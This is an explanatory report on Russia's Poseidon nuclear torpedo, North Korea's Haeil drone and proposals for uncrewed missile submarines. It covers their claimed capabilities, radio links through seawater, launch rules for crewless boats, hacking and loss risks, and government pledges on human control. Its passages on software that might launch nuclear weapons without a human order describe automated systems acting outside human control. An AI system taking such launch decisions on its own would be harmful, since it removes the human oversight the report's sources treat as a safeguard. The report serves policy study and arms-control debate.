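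Some analysts suspected that Poseidon was a hoax too. The Polish institute PISM's analysis, *Russia’s Status-6 Nuclear Submarine Drone (Poseidon)*, recalls that in 1965 mock-ups and staged photographs convinced American intelligence that a Soviet missile called the GR-1 was a real weapon. Faking Poseidon would have cost far more, because the hoax would have included a test submarine, the Sarov. Russia began work on the Sarov when it had little money for submarines, and launched it in 2007. The Sarov has a hangar about 24 metres long and no combat role, and Covert Shores' *Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear Autonomous Torpedo demystified* argues that only a very large torpedo would explain it. Lemmer (2022), in *Poseidon*, a briefing for the Hertie School in Berlin, reports that American intelligence had counted at least 11 trials and expected the weapon to enter service in 2027.

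In late October 2025 Putin announced the most important test so far. He said that a submarine had launched a Poseidon on its booster engine, and that the reactor had then started and run "for a certain period of time", which he did not specify. He called this a first, so the earlier trials had apparently not got that far. At 70 knots, Poseidon would need about 77 hours to cover the 10,000 kilometres in the leaked document, and no public evidence shows that the reactor has ever run that long.

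On 26 July 2026 Putin said that Poseidon was in its final stage and that Russia was moving towards putting it on combat duty, according to the state broadcaster Vesti. He had also said in May that the work was nearly finished. Portal Obronny's *2M39 Posejdon*, a Polish report from October, notes that Russia has postponed the date several times.

### Claims and estimates

The table separates what Russian officials, state media and the leaked document have claimed from what outsiders think.

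| Property | Russian claim | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Size | not stated | 18–25 m long, 1.5–2 m across |
| Reactor | small and nuclear | probably cooled by lead and bismuth |
| Range | 10,000 km | no practical limit |
| Speed | 60–70 knots, or over 108 | about 70 knots |
| Depth | more than 1,000 m | about 1,000 m |
| Warhead | "massive", or conventional | about 2 megatons |
| Recall after launch | not stated | unknown |
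| Choice of its own target | not stated | no evidence of it |

Both speeds come from the Russian state news agency TASS. To exceed 108 knots, Poseidon would have to travel inside a bubble of gas, a technique called supercavitation. Covert Shores' *Poseidon Torpedo Supercavitation* rejects the claim because the leaked picture shows a pump-jet, which works by pushing water. A rough drag calculation for a smooth hull 24 metres long and two metres across gives about 10 megawatts of propulsive power at 70 knots and nearly 30 at 100 knots. The lower figure seems within reach of a very compact reactor, but the higher one is hard to believe in a hull that also has to hold a warhead.

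*Poseidon*, from the military blog bmanalysis, considers a lead-bismuth reactor the most plausible kind because it is so compact. The Alfa submarines used the same coolant and needed boilers in port to keep it liquid. Putin's account of the test suggests that Poseidon's reactor starts only after launch. If the coolant is lead-bismuth, the carrier submarine's crew would have the added work of either keeping the metal hot throughout the patrol or melting it before launch.

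Estimates of the yield of Poseidon's warhead range from two to 100 megatons. The largest bomb ever exploded was a Soviet one designed for 100 megatons and tested at about half that. It was eight metres long and 2.1 metres wide and weighed about 27 tonnes, so a copy would take up a third of Poseidon's length and be slightly too wide to fit. The blog considers two to ten megatons credible, which is still enough to destroy any port.

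Poseidon is very unlikely to be able to raise a radioactive wave up to 500 metres high, though Russian commentators also say it could. An earthquake causes a tsunami by moving a huge area of seabed at once, which produces waves long enough to cross an ocean, while an explosion produces short waves that soon die away. The danger is to the area around the explosion. In 1946 the United States exploded a 23-kiloton bomb under water at Bikini Atoll, and the spray left the surrounding ships dangerously radioactive. A far larger explosion in a shallow harbour would flood the waterfront and contaminate it for years.

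### Crewed submarines carry it

A Poseidon is too big for an ordinary torpedo tube, so Russia has had to build or convert submarines for it. The first operational carrier, the Belgorod, has been in service since 2022. It is 184 metres long and can probably hold six Poseidons. Russia also uses it for other work, such as spying and carrying a smaller deep-diving submarine, so it may not always be available for nuclear patrols.

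The Khabarovsk is the first submarine that Russia designed to carry Poseidon. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, describes it as a shortened version of the Borei, Russia's newest missile submarine, without the section for ballistic missiles. The yard began building it in 2014 and launched it in November 2025, although the navy had expected it in service by 2020. Russian military blogs reported that it left for trials in the White Sea on 17 August 2026. It will join the Pacific Fleet, where Russia is building a base for its Poseidons.

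Work on a second boat of the class, the Orenburg, began in 2025. Nilsen could not establish whether the yard had started a third. Portal Obronny mentions a carrier under construction called the Ulyanovsk, which may be the Orenburg under another name. Asia Times cites the naval historian Norman Polmar as saying that Russia wants 30 Poseidons on four submarines. Four boats with six each would carry 24, and the other six may be spares.

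Volný puts the Khabarovsk's crew at about 100, or 17 sailors for each weapon. A Columbia has ten for each missile, and each of those missiles carries several warheads. Poseidon therefore doesn't take people off the patrol, because, like a ballistic missile, it travels without a crew only on the trip to the target.

The carrier is also as exposed as any other submarine. An enemy that sinks the Khabarovsk before it fires destroys six weapons at once. Poseidon's range lets the boat stay in guarded waters near Russia, but Russian missile submarines can already do that.

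### What it adds to Russia's deterrent

Poseidon can evade missile defences because it never leaves the water. This would matter if the United States could destroy most of Russia's missiles in a first strike and shoot down the rest. Jim Mattis, then the American defence secretary, said in 2018 that the weapon did not change the nuclear balance, since Russian missiles could already reach American cities. Russia has roughly 1,800 deployed strategic warheads, so 24 Poseidons would add little unless American defences became far better.

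Russia may reasonably want insurance against that, because a submarine it orders today will serve for decades. But it had cheaper options. Lemmer quotes Michael Kofman, an American specialist on the Russian armed forces, who wrote that improving existing weapons would have been "infinitely cheaper". Missiles can carry more decoys or fly on less predictable paths, and they can hit targets that Poseidon cannot.

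Horowitz and colleagues point out that a torpedo cannot reach missile silos, command bunkers or cities far inland. An underwater explosion would also probably destroy less of a coastal city than a missile warhead of the same yield exploding above it. The limited reach would matter less against an enemy whose important targets are mostly by the sea.

The Russian defence ministry says that Poseidon can also attack aircraft carriers and the ships around them. bmanalysis uses a standard engineering formula to estimate that a two-megaton explosion could severely damage ships about five kilometres away, although the formula leaves out the effects of depth and the seabed. The ships would be difficult to find, because a carrier moving at 30 knots can travel 300 nautical miles in the ten hours that Poseidon would need to cover 700. Poseidon would need to receive new directions on the way or find the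 ships with its own sonar. The Alfa submarine could not hear anything on its sonar at 20 knots or more, so Poseidon would almost certainly have to slow down to listen.

Several Western analysts think Poseidon's main use is to frighten people. William Alberque, an arms control specialist, describes it as a retaliatory weapon that Putin in practice uses as a psychological tool. In August 2026 a Russian television presenter proposed giving the British three days to learn to breathe under water before firing Poseidon at them. Making such threats costs no money, and the weapon does not have to work very well for Russians to make them.

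### Two days to New York

A missile fired from Russia reaches the United States in about 40 minutes. Horowitz and colleagues calculated how long a Poseidon travelling at 70 knots would take to reach New York from three places. They appear to have divided ordinary miles by a speed in nautical miles an hour, which makes their times about 15 per cent too long. The table gives their figures, the corrected times, and the times at a quieter 20 knots.

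| Launch point | Distance (miles) | Published time, 70 knots | Corrected time, 70 knots | Time at 20 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland | 2,900 | 41 hours | 36 hours | 5 days |
| Near Bear Island, north of Norway | 4,000 | 57 hours | 50 hours | 7 days |
| Near Bermuda | 750 | 10.5 hours | 9 hours | 33 hours |

This delay hardly weakens Poseidon as a deterrent. Leaders deciding whether to attack Russia would have to expect to lose New York, whether in 40 minutes or in two days. Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, asks in Brookings' *Russia's perhaps not real super torpedo* whether military planners would want to wait so long. They might not mind if they see the weapon purely as revenge. Lemmer reports that some analysts call it a "third-strike" weapon because it could arrive days after both sides had fired their missiles.

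The delay becomes dangerous when the two sides try to stop fighting. If Russia launched several Poseidons from near Bear Island and agreed to a ceasefire 24 hours later, the weapons would still be a day away from New York. If Russia could not call them back, it could not keep its promise, and an American president who knew they were coming would have less reason to honour the ceasefire.

Nobody outside Russia knows whether Poseidon can be recalled after launch. No radio signal could carry an order down to 1,000 metres, so the weapon would have to come up at set times to receive one, or slow down enough to detect a sound signal. The depth and speed that protect it from an enemy would therefore also make it hard to recall. A recall system would also be risky, because an enemy might learn to imitate the order. Even if the recall worked, the Americans would have no way to check that the weapons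 had turned round.

Launching from closer to the target would reduce the problem to about nine hours, but the crewed carrier would then have to cross the Atlantic and risk being found. Russia could also tell the United States the weapons' routes so that it could try to destroy them, but this would require much trust between governments that had just fought a nuclear war.

### How much it decides for itself

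A Poseidon must at least steer, control its depth and run its reactor without help. A simple version would only follow a route to a city chosen before launch. Horowitz and colleagues quote a Russian source suggesting that it might use AI to evade submarine hunters. Sutton instead expects simple and reliable route planning, which seems more likely for a weapon that few people will ever be able to test over its full range.

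Lemmer also raises the possibility that Poseidon could roam the ocean for months, waiting for an order to attack. Thomas Siu, in the American naval journal *Proceedings*, imagines Poseidons on patrol receiving that order from the Soviet-built Perimeter system. Asia Times repeats the scenario, but nobody has published evidence that Poseidon can wait in this way. It would need a reactor that could run unattended for months and a way to receive orders at sea, which would in effect make it a small uncrewed submarine with one warhead.

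Russia may get closer to such a vessel even if Poseidon never becomes one. Lemmer notes that the project could test small reactors for later underwater drones. On 27 November 2026 Aleksei Dyumin, an aide to Putin, told Vesti that the submarine fleet had orders to develop a range of uncrewed vehicles for tasks including strikes and reconnaissance. He did not say that any would carry nuclear weapons.

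### Fast and loud, or slow and quiet

At 70 knots Poseidon would be very loud. By Miasnikov's sixth-power rule, it would make about 33 decibels more flow noise than at 20 knots, or roughly 1,800 times as much sound power. The reactor plant would also have to run at much higher power, and the narrow hull leaves little room for sound insulation. Fixed listening systems might well detect the weapon many hours before it arrived.

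Stopping a Poseidon would be harder. An ordinary torpedo travels at about 50 knots, too slow to catch a Poseidon from behind, so it can reach one only from ahead, within about 46 degrees on either side of the Poseidon's course. It would also have to work at a depth of about 1,000 metres, which is too deep for most torpedoes. Covert Shores' *Countering Russian Poseidon Torpedo* therefore proposes laying hydrophones and torpedo-releasing mines across the weapon's likely path. The United States once had a missile that could drop a nuclear depth charge on a submarine 55 kilometres away, but retired it around the end of the Cold War.

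At 20 knots the same weapon would be much quieter, but a torpedo could easily catch it. The trip from Bear Island would also take a week, during which the weapon might break down or pass near a listening device. Russia can vary the speed along the route, for example by going slowly past known sensors and sprinting at the end, but the weapon can't be quiet and fast at the same time.

Richard Connolly, who studies Russian defence policy at the Royal United Services Institute, doubts that a defence against Poseidon is worth billions. He argues in Slovenske novice that Russia would fire it only after a general nuclear war had begun, and that nobody would be left to benefit. He may be right about attacks on cities, but Horowitz and colleagues describe a different use, in which Russia explodes a nuclear weapon among enemy ships to frighten their government into stopping a war. A defence for the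 fleet would make more sense if Russia ever planned for that.

### North Korea's Haeil

Haeil means tsunami in Korean. North Korea announced tests of several versions in 2023 and 2024. Its state news agency claimed that in April 2023 the Haeil-2 travelled 1,000 kilometres under water in 71 hours and 6 minutes and hit a simulated target. That is an average of 7.6 knots, about a ninth of Poseidon's likely speed.

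Star's *Kuzey Kore'den nükleer İHA hamlesi*, a Turkish report from September 2025, describes the vehicle as about 13 metres long and 1.5 metres wide. The figures come from a North Korean military official who spoke to Daily NK, a news site in Seoul. A vehicle of that size displaces about 23 tonnes, slightly more than Britain's Excalibur. At 7.6 knots it would need roughly 10 kilowatts, or about 700 kilowatt-hours for the whole trip. About 3.5 tonnes of lithium batteries could supply that. The claimed range is therefore quite possible, although no outsider has confirmed it.

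A battery would also give the Haeil enough range, because North Korea's enemies are so close. Busan, South Korea's largest port, is about 500 kilometres by sea from the North Korean naval base at Wonsan, so a Haeil could get there in a day and a half. It could also reach every other South Korean port and some in western Japan. For North Korea, a battery therefore does much of what Russia needs a reactor for, at a small fraction of the cost.

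The rest of the system is more doubtful. TV Azteca's *Corea del Norte realiza prueba con un dron submarino nuclear* cited analysts who questioned whether the vehicle was ready for service. The official who spoke to Daily NK said the armed forces had told several naval units to prepare for it, but trials would decide whether it carried a nuclear warhead. He was also unsure how well it would work in a war. A slow vehicle has to find a harbour entrance after many hours in strong currents, and a navigation error of one per cent would put it five kilometres off course after 500 kilometres. North Korea also has missiles that could hit Busan within minutes.

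South Korea cannot dismiss the threat. In *North Korea's underwater threat demands vigilance*, Jeong notes that a North Korean torpedo sank the corvette Cheonan in 2010 and warns against treating repeated weapons tests as bluff. Even if North Korea has not solved any of the problems of a nuclear warhead, a Haeil with ordinary explosives could damage a port or a ship.

A Haeil has a range of 1,000 kilometres, so it could leave from a North Korean harbour without a crewed submarine to carry it. In that respect it relies less on sailors than Poseidon does. But its battery lasts about three days at cruising speed, so it cannot hide at sea for months. It has to wait on land or in port until somebody decides to use it, and an enemy could destroy it there in a first strike. North Korea could make such a strike harder by scattering the vehicles among small harbours and coastal tunnels, as it could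 with missile trucks.

Haeil has not replaced the crewed submarine in North Korean plans either. In December 2026, South Korea's Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the hull of the North's nuclear-powered missile submarine was nearly finished, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea appears to be nearing exterior completion of nuclear-powered sub* (2026). The agency gave no details about a reactor or about when the submarine would enter service.

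### What arms control covers

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, never covered Poseidon. The treaty, signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers. Poseidon is a torpedo, so it did not count towards these limits. Either side could raise a new kind of strategic weapon for discussion, but the other did not have to agree to count it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, before Poseidon had entered service. Russia is as free to build Poseidons as it was before, but the two countries no longer have the treaty to which they could most easily have added them.

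Russia also has no duty to tell the United States about Poseidon tests. Under a 1988 agreement, the two countries warn each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. Maxim Starchak, cited by Asia Times, argues that the lack of a similar rule for Poseidon could keep American forces on constant alert. The danger is probably smaller than with missiles, because Poseidon would take days to arrive, giving the United States far more time to find out what is happening.

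A new treaty could include Poseidon without much difficulty. Thirty weapons with one warhead each would use only 2 per cent of the old New START limit of 1,550. Analysts can count the carrier submarines in satellite images while the yard is building them, and inspectors could check how many weapons each one holds. North Korea, which was never a party to New START, would be a much harder case.

A version of Poseidon that waits on the seabed would be harder to count. Covert Shores' *Status 6 KANYON* (2018) lists such a variant under the name Skif, and Lemmer reports rumours that special surface ships would lower it to the bottom and later recover it. If it exists, Skif is closer to an uncrewed nuclear patrol than Poseidon or Haeil, because it would need no carrier and could wait for orders with nobody near it. But it could not move while it waited, so an enemy that found it could target it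 like a missile silo. The enemy might find it just by following the ships that service it.

The Seabed Treaty of 1971, which Russia and the United States have joined, forbids placing nuclear weapons or launchers for them on the seabed more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. A Skif in the middle of the Atlantic would break that rule. Russia might argue that a Poseidon lying on the bottom is a vessel at rest, which the treaty allows for submarines, but the argument would be weak for a weapon inside a fixed launcher. Russia may put nuclear weapons on the seabed within 12 nautical miles of its own shores. Poseidon could reach America from there, so obeying the treaty would do little more than lengthen its journey to the target.

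## Giving orders to a missile submarine with nobody aboard

A government needs assurance that its missile submarines will fire when it properly orders them to (positive control) and will not fire otherwise (negative control). On today's submarines, the crew provides much of both. With nobody aboard, radio links and software would have to provide all of it. No navy has announced that it is trying to do this.

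### The proposal of 2016

*Drone Boomers*, a 2016 article in *International Affairs Review*, argued that some states might build uncrewed missile submarines anyway. ("Boomer" is American naval slang for a missile submarine.) The article begins with a hypothesis from Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defence, that authoritarian governments see people as a weakness and will therefore move towards fully automated weapons. Russia seemed to fit this hypothesis, since it was discussing uncrewed strategic bombers and had just revealed Poseidon.

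The other argument for removing the crew is that the submarine could be harder to detect. Satellites with lasers, infrared sensors and radar were getting better at detecting submarines near the surface, and the simplest defence is to stay deep. The article says that a crewed boat has to come up at least every three months, which adds to its exposure each time, while an uncrewed one could stay down almost indefinitely. Newer nuclear states such as India and Pakistan, which were still designing their first weapons and platforms, might find that attractive.

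Horowitz and colleagues give Work's hypothesis some support by pointing out that a regime that fears a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can control them. But the regime would then have to trust its programmers. Also, ten years after the article's prediction, Russia's newest submarine that carries Poseidon still has a crew of about 100.

The detection argument is weaker. Stefanick found no evidence that radar satellites can reliably track a submarine that stays deep and slow. An uncrewed boat would still need to communicate and check its position. If it never came near the surface, it would be very hard to find, but its government would struggle to give it orders.

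The article calls the difficulty of communicating by radio under water the most powerful reason against crewless nuclear-armed submarines. Signals that reach a submerged boat are slow and go only one way, so the owner would have to leave most decisions to software. The owner would also have to keep the boat working for months without human contact, protect it from tampering, and accept a smaller margin for error in a crisis. The article concludes that most states may refuse, but that Russia might accept these drawbacks for what the article calls an "ill-conceived deterrent".

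### How an order gets through seawater

Salt water conducts electricity, so it quickly absorbs radio waves, and it absorbs high frequencies much faster than low ones. In seawater of average saltiness, a wave loses about 63 per cent of its strength over a distance of

*δ* ≈ 250 / √*f*

where *δ* is in metres and *f* is the frequency in hertz. The strength falls to 1 per cent after 4.6 times that distance. The table applies the formula to three kinds of radio link. The last column assumes an order of 150 characters, about the length that public accounts give for an American launch order.

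| Link | Frequency | Depth at which 1% of the strength is left | Time to send an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 300 megahertz | 7 cm | under a second |
| Very low frequency (VLF) | 20 kilohertz | 8 m | about 24 seconds at 50 bits a second |
| Extremely low frequency (ELF) | 76 hertz | 130 m | about 12 hours |

The United States ran an extremely low frequency (ELF) transmitter until 2004. It needed about 15 minutes to send three letters, enough to tell a submarine to come up for a longer message. Very low frequency (VLF) radio can carry a complete launch order, so International Affairs Review is too pessimistic in describing it as having the same limit as ELF. A submarine can receive a VLF message while staying much deeper than eight metres by trailing a wire or a buoy near the surface. But VLF is far too slow for steering a boat, sending it sonar data or diagnosing a broken pump.

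These links are one-way because the transmitters are too large for a submarine to carry. A VLF station on land has masts hundreds of metres high, and the American ELF system used more than 100 kilometres of wire. A submarine can answer only by raising a mast or releasing a buoy, which may reveal its position. Headquarters therefore repeats an order without knowing which boats have received it.

A fixed VLF station is an easy target in a nuclear war, so the United States also has aircraft that could send orders after an attack on the ground stations. The aircraft transmit VLF messages from a trailing wire about eight kilometres long.

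International Affairs Review suggests another link, a network of underwater acoustic telephones through which an uncrewed boat could check in. This might work in waters the boat's owner controls. Elsewhere, an enemy could listen for the boat's replies or wait near the telephones for it to check in.

### What the crew does with an order

According to public accounts of American practice, the president gives the order to a military command centre, which turns it into a coded message. The message specifies the war plan and launch time and contains codes that prove it is genuine. On the submarine, two officers compare those codes with a set kept in a locked safe. The message also includes the combination of a second safe that holds a key needed for firing, so the crew can't launch without an order from outside. The captain and several others then have to act together. The first missile can leave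 about 15 minutes after the president's order.

Britain relies more on the people aboard. Its boats have no lock that only an outside code can open, and the government trusts naval discipline to prevent an unauthorised launch. Each new prime minister also handwrites a letter to the commander of each of the four missile submarines. The letter stays in a safe aboard, and the commander may open it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government and nobody with authority is left to give orders. One check is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread. Their contents are secret, but people familiar with the system have described the choices as retaliating, holding fire, leaving the decision to the commander, or putting the submarine under an ally's command.

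If an attack cut every link to the submarines, an American crew would therefore have working missiles but no key to launch them, while a British commander could still retaliate. The United States accepts this risk because it has many transmitters and a long line of successors to the president. Britain has a greater need for instructions already aboard, because a few warheads could kill most of its government and it may have only one boat at sea.

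Software could easily compare codes and unlock a missile when they match. It would be a poorer replacement for the several people who have to agree, any of whom can refuse if something looks wrong. It would be worse still at the British commander's task of deciding from scraps of evidence whether Britain still has a government. A prime minister could leave a computer an instruction to retaliate or to hold fire, but "use your own judgement" would mean something quite different if given to a program.

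If messages stop, a crew can also look for the cause by testing the receiver, trying another antenna, or raising a mast to listen for ordinary radio stations. Software could try the same steps, but it could not repair a damaged antenna, and every extra minute near the surface would increase the risk of detection.

### Three ways to program the boat

An uncrewed missile submarine needs a rule for what to do when it stops receiving messages from its government. It could wait indefinitely for an order, return home, or launch. The table shows what would happen under each rule.

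| Rule | Radio fails by accident in peacetime | Attack destroys the government and its transmitters |
|---|---|---|
| Launch only on a received order | Boat keeps hiding | Boat never fires |
| Return home if contact is lost | Boat leaves its patrol and sails to port | Boat sails to a port that may no longer exist |
| Launch if contact is lost | Boat starts a nuclear war, unless another check stops it | Boat retaliates |

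**Launching only on a received order** is close to what American submarines do now. It is the safest of the three rules, because a broken radio, a dead battery or a software crash leaves the missiles in their tubes. Its weakness is that an attacker can prevent a launch without finding the submarines, by destroying the transmitters and killing the people authorized to use them.

Suppose eight boats are at sea, each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving an attack, and the government has a 90 per cent chance of getting an order out. At least one boat is almost certain to survive, but the chance of retaliation is still only about 90 per cent, and it would be the same with 80 boats. Because a single communications failure would stop every boat from firing, the money saved on crews would be better spent on relay aircraft than on more boats. A crewed American fleet has much the same weakness, though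 its sailors can repair an antenna or improvise another way to listen.

Drones are commonly programmed to return home if they lose contact, which suits them because an aircraft that circles instead soon runs out of fuel. The same rule would help recover a missile submarine whose receiver had failed and which would otherwise roam with warheads aboard until its reactor ran out. But an enemy could also use the rule to bring in the whole fleet. If the enemy jammed or destroyed the transmitters for long enough, every boat would leave the open ocean and head for the straits and harbour mouths where submarines are easiest to find. A boat 2,000 nautical miles away would take 17 days to get home at five knots. It could still fire if an order reached it on the way, so at first the rule would not weaken retaliation, but the boat's chance of firing would fall as it got closer to port.

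A designer could soften the rule by sending the boat to a quiet meeting place instead of a port, or by making it wait a month before moving. A long wait would make jamming less useful to an enemy but would delay the recovery of a faulty boat.

**Launching if contact is lost** is the only one of the three rules that guarantees retaliation after an attack has killed everyone who could order it, but it is also the only one under which a fault can start a war. A submarine that only listens for signals can't distinguish a destroyed government from a broken transmitter or a loose antenna on board, so it would need a second sign that a nuclear attack had taken place.

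Perimeter, the Soviet system that could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker, had sensors across Soviet territory to detect signs of a nuclear attack. A submarine in mid-ocean has no such network. Its hydrophones might detect an explosion in the sea, but probably not one over a city far inland. It would therefore have much less evidence than Perimeter of whether an attack had happened, and no officers aboard to decide whether to launch.

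Small error rates add up over the life of a fleet. Eight boats at sea for 42 years make 336 boat-years. If the chance that a boat wrongly concludes that its country has been destroyed is one in 10,000 a year, the chance of at least one accidental launch is 1 − 0.9999³³⁶, or about 3 per cent. If the yearly error rate is one in 1,000, the chance of a launch is 29 per cent. Nobody could measure such rates in advance, since that would take thousands of boat-years of trials.

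A government could reduce the exposure by switching the rule on only in a crisis, as the Soviet leaders would have done with Perimeter. If the rule were on for a total of 30 days over those 42 years, eight boats would spend less than one boat-year under it. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the danger over the whole period would be under one in 1,000. But errors are most likely in a crisis. An enemy might bomb a VLF station with conventional weapons, or a nuclear explosion somewhere else might look like the start of an attack. If that made errors 100 times likelier, the danger would rise to about 6 per cent. The government would also have to reach every boat to switch the rule off again, the same problem as recalling a Poseidon.

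Some governments may still want such a rule. Former Soviet officers told interviewers that Perimeter was meant to calm their own leaders, who could wait out an ambiguous warning knowing that retaliation would follow even if they were killed. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue that a machine would launch a nuclear strike even if the consequences were terrible or the strike was irrational. Their experiments give some support to the idea that this makes automated threats more believable. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear policy provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, but does not specify whether people or machines would carry it out.

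A compromise based on the British letters would leave the judgement to people outside the uncrewed submarine. Officers in a bunker, an aircraft or a crewed submarine could hold the codes for a group of uncrewed boats and use them if the government were destroyed. But the officers would still need a radio link to the boats, and an enemy would have good reason to look for the officers first.

### Loss, capture and hacking

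Horowitz and colleagues set out the main case against uncrewed nuclear platforms in general, which is that each patrol with live weapons is another chance to lose control of the platform. A crew has physical control of the weapons. Without a crew, the owner depends on an encrypted link and on built-in rules, such as returning home when the link fails, and either can fail. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran, and the Iranian government got the aircraft and its technology. If the drone had carried nuclear weapons, Iran might have got a warhead too.

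An uncrewed platform that breaks down may be lost with its weapons. A rival may capture it, which would cause a diplomatic crisis even if the warheads were useless to the captor. At worst, a platform out of control could lead another country to believe that an attack had begun. For a submarine, loss is surely the most likely of these outcomes, since a boat that fails at sea usually sinks.

Crewed vessels can be hacked too, but sailors can unplug a cable or shut down a computer that is behaving strangely, and an uncrewed platform has nobody aboard to do this. Possible ways in include radio and the software that technicians use for maintenance. Cutting the radio link would prevent some attacks, but the owner would then be unable to recall the platform. In the worst case, which Horowitz and his co-authors consider unlikely, a third party takes over one state's nuclear platform and uses it to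 start a war between two others.

A submarine is better protected than an aircraft against intrusion by radio. It listens to a slow, one-way signal, and its designers could build it to accept only a few short, fixed kinds of message. Dockyards and suppliers are probably the greater worry, because the same software would go into every boat. One hidden flaw could disable the whole force, and the government might discover the flaw only when the boats failed to carry out an order.

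Ordinary software errors can do as much harm as an enemy. In 2007 eight American F-22 fighters lost their navigation systems and some of their fuel and communications systems when they crossed the international date line. Their pilots got home by following tanker aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues note that NASA reduced errors in the space shuttle's software almost to nothing, but this took large teams for only about 500,000 lines of code, while the F-35 fighter has more than 20 million.

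A submarine's designers could avoid part of this problem by keeping the launch controls separate from the boat's other systems. A small device that checks codes and unlocks missiles would not need AI and might need only a few thousand lines of code. Engineers could prove mathematically that it follows its rules. They could not prove in the same way that the rest of the boat would still be working when the order came, or that the person sending the order had the authority to do so.

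Senior American officers have been wary of putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. An air force study of remotely piloted aircraft concluded that using them for nuclear strikes might not be technically feasible without new safeguards, and that the service might not consider it even with them. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the American nuclear bombers, said he wanted people aboard the new B-21 for nuclear missions, although its designers had made the crew optional. A Russian air force general, by contrast, suggested in 2012 that an uncrewed nuclear bomber could enter service in the 2040s.

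### The case for trusting machines

Supporters of automation can reply that nuclear forces already depend on it, since ballistic missiles steer themselves and nobody can call them back. Automation has gone further on land. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, but computers could reportedly restore the targets in about ten seconds. Horowitz and colleagues cite a report that a Russian missile fired without a flight plan would automatically revert to its wartime target. This example does little to support their case, because an accidental launch could then destroy an American city.

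Missiles are also a weak precedent because they fly for only about half an hour, while an uncrewed submarine would have to operate correctly for months.

The better argument for removing the crew is that people make mistakes too. In October 1962 American ships were dropping small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface near Cuba. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and some of those aboard later recalled that the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and wanted to prepare his nuclear torpedo. By these accounts Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. An uncrewed boat that launched only on a received order would not have fired in that situation, though Arkhipov's admirers see the episode as proof that nuclear weapons need a human being nearby.

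Stanislav Petrov's case supports the other side. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported, with its highest level of confidence, that five American missiles were on the way. Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the odds of a real attack were about even and reported a malfunction. A machine following its instructions would have passed the warning on. A person could help because the satellite system was wrong in a way its designers had not foreseen.

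Keeping people in the process does not guarantee that they will use their judgement. In 2003 American Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. The crews had the final decision to fire, but they trusted a radar display that was wrong. Psychologists call this excessive trust in machines automation bias. An officer ashore who approves whatever the computer proposes would meet many definitions of human control but add little safety.

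Submarines with crews can also get much of the benefit of automation. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that software could detect corrupted messages, route orders around damaged parts of a network and guard against unauthorised launches. Drones that stay aloft for long periods could replace lost communications satellites. The United States has had an automatic network for sending orders to its nuclear forces since 1968, and once someone had started a message, it could get through even if the command centres were then destroyed. These measures would make an order more likely to reach a submarine, whether people or software receive it.

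### What governments have promised

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. None of the promises mentions submarines, and most are about who decides to use a weapon.

The Biden administration's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, so the American commitment covers more than the decision itself. In December 2024 Congress put a related policy into the annual defence act. It states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of messages from command authorities and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The policy has no penalty attached, but it is harder to drop than a review, which each administration can rewrite.

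In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on what the White House called "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported that a Chinese government summary made the same point, and that the agreement was the first step of its kind between the two countries. It was unclear whether further talks would follow.

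A year later, on 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demanded "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies affirming that no such system that includes AI will by itself start a decision to use nuclear weapons. It took note of the Biden-Xi statement and of a French and British commitment to human involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions".

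The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while the other nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. The three Western powers objected that the text left out the benefits of AI, and China gave a similar reason. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the resolution, which is not legally binding, as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with these risks. A broader resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia again opposed, according to the United Nations.

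Britain, France and the United States had already promised, in their own words, not to let machines launch nuclear weapons, so their votes do not show that they want machines to do so. They were probably reluctant to let countries without nuclear weapons set the terms.

Governments further discussed human control of nuclear weapons and military AI in 2026 but settled little. On 19 October an Indian representative told a UN disarmament meeting that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen a month later, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said both had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that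 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would certainly cover a nuclear strike, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how much involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor it.

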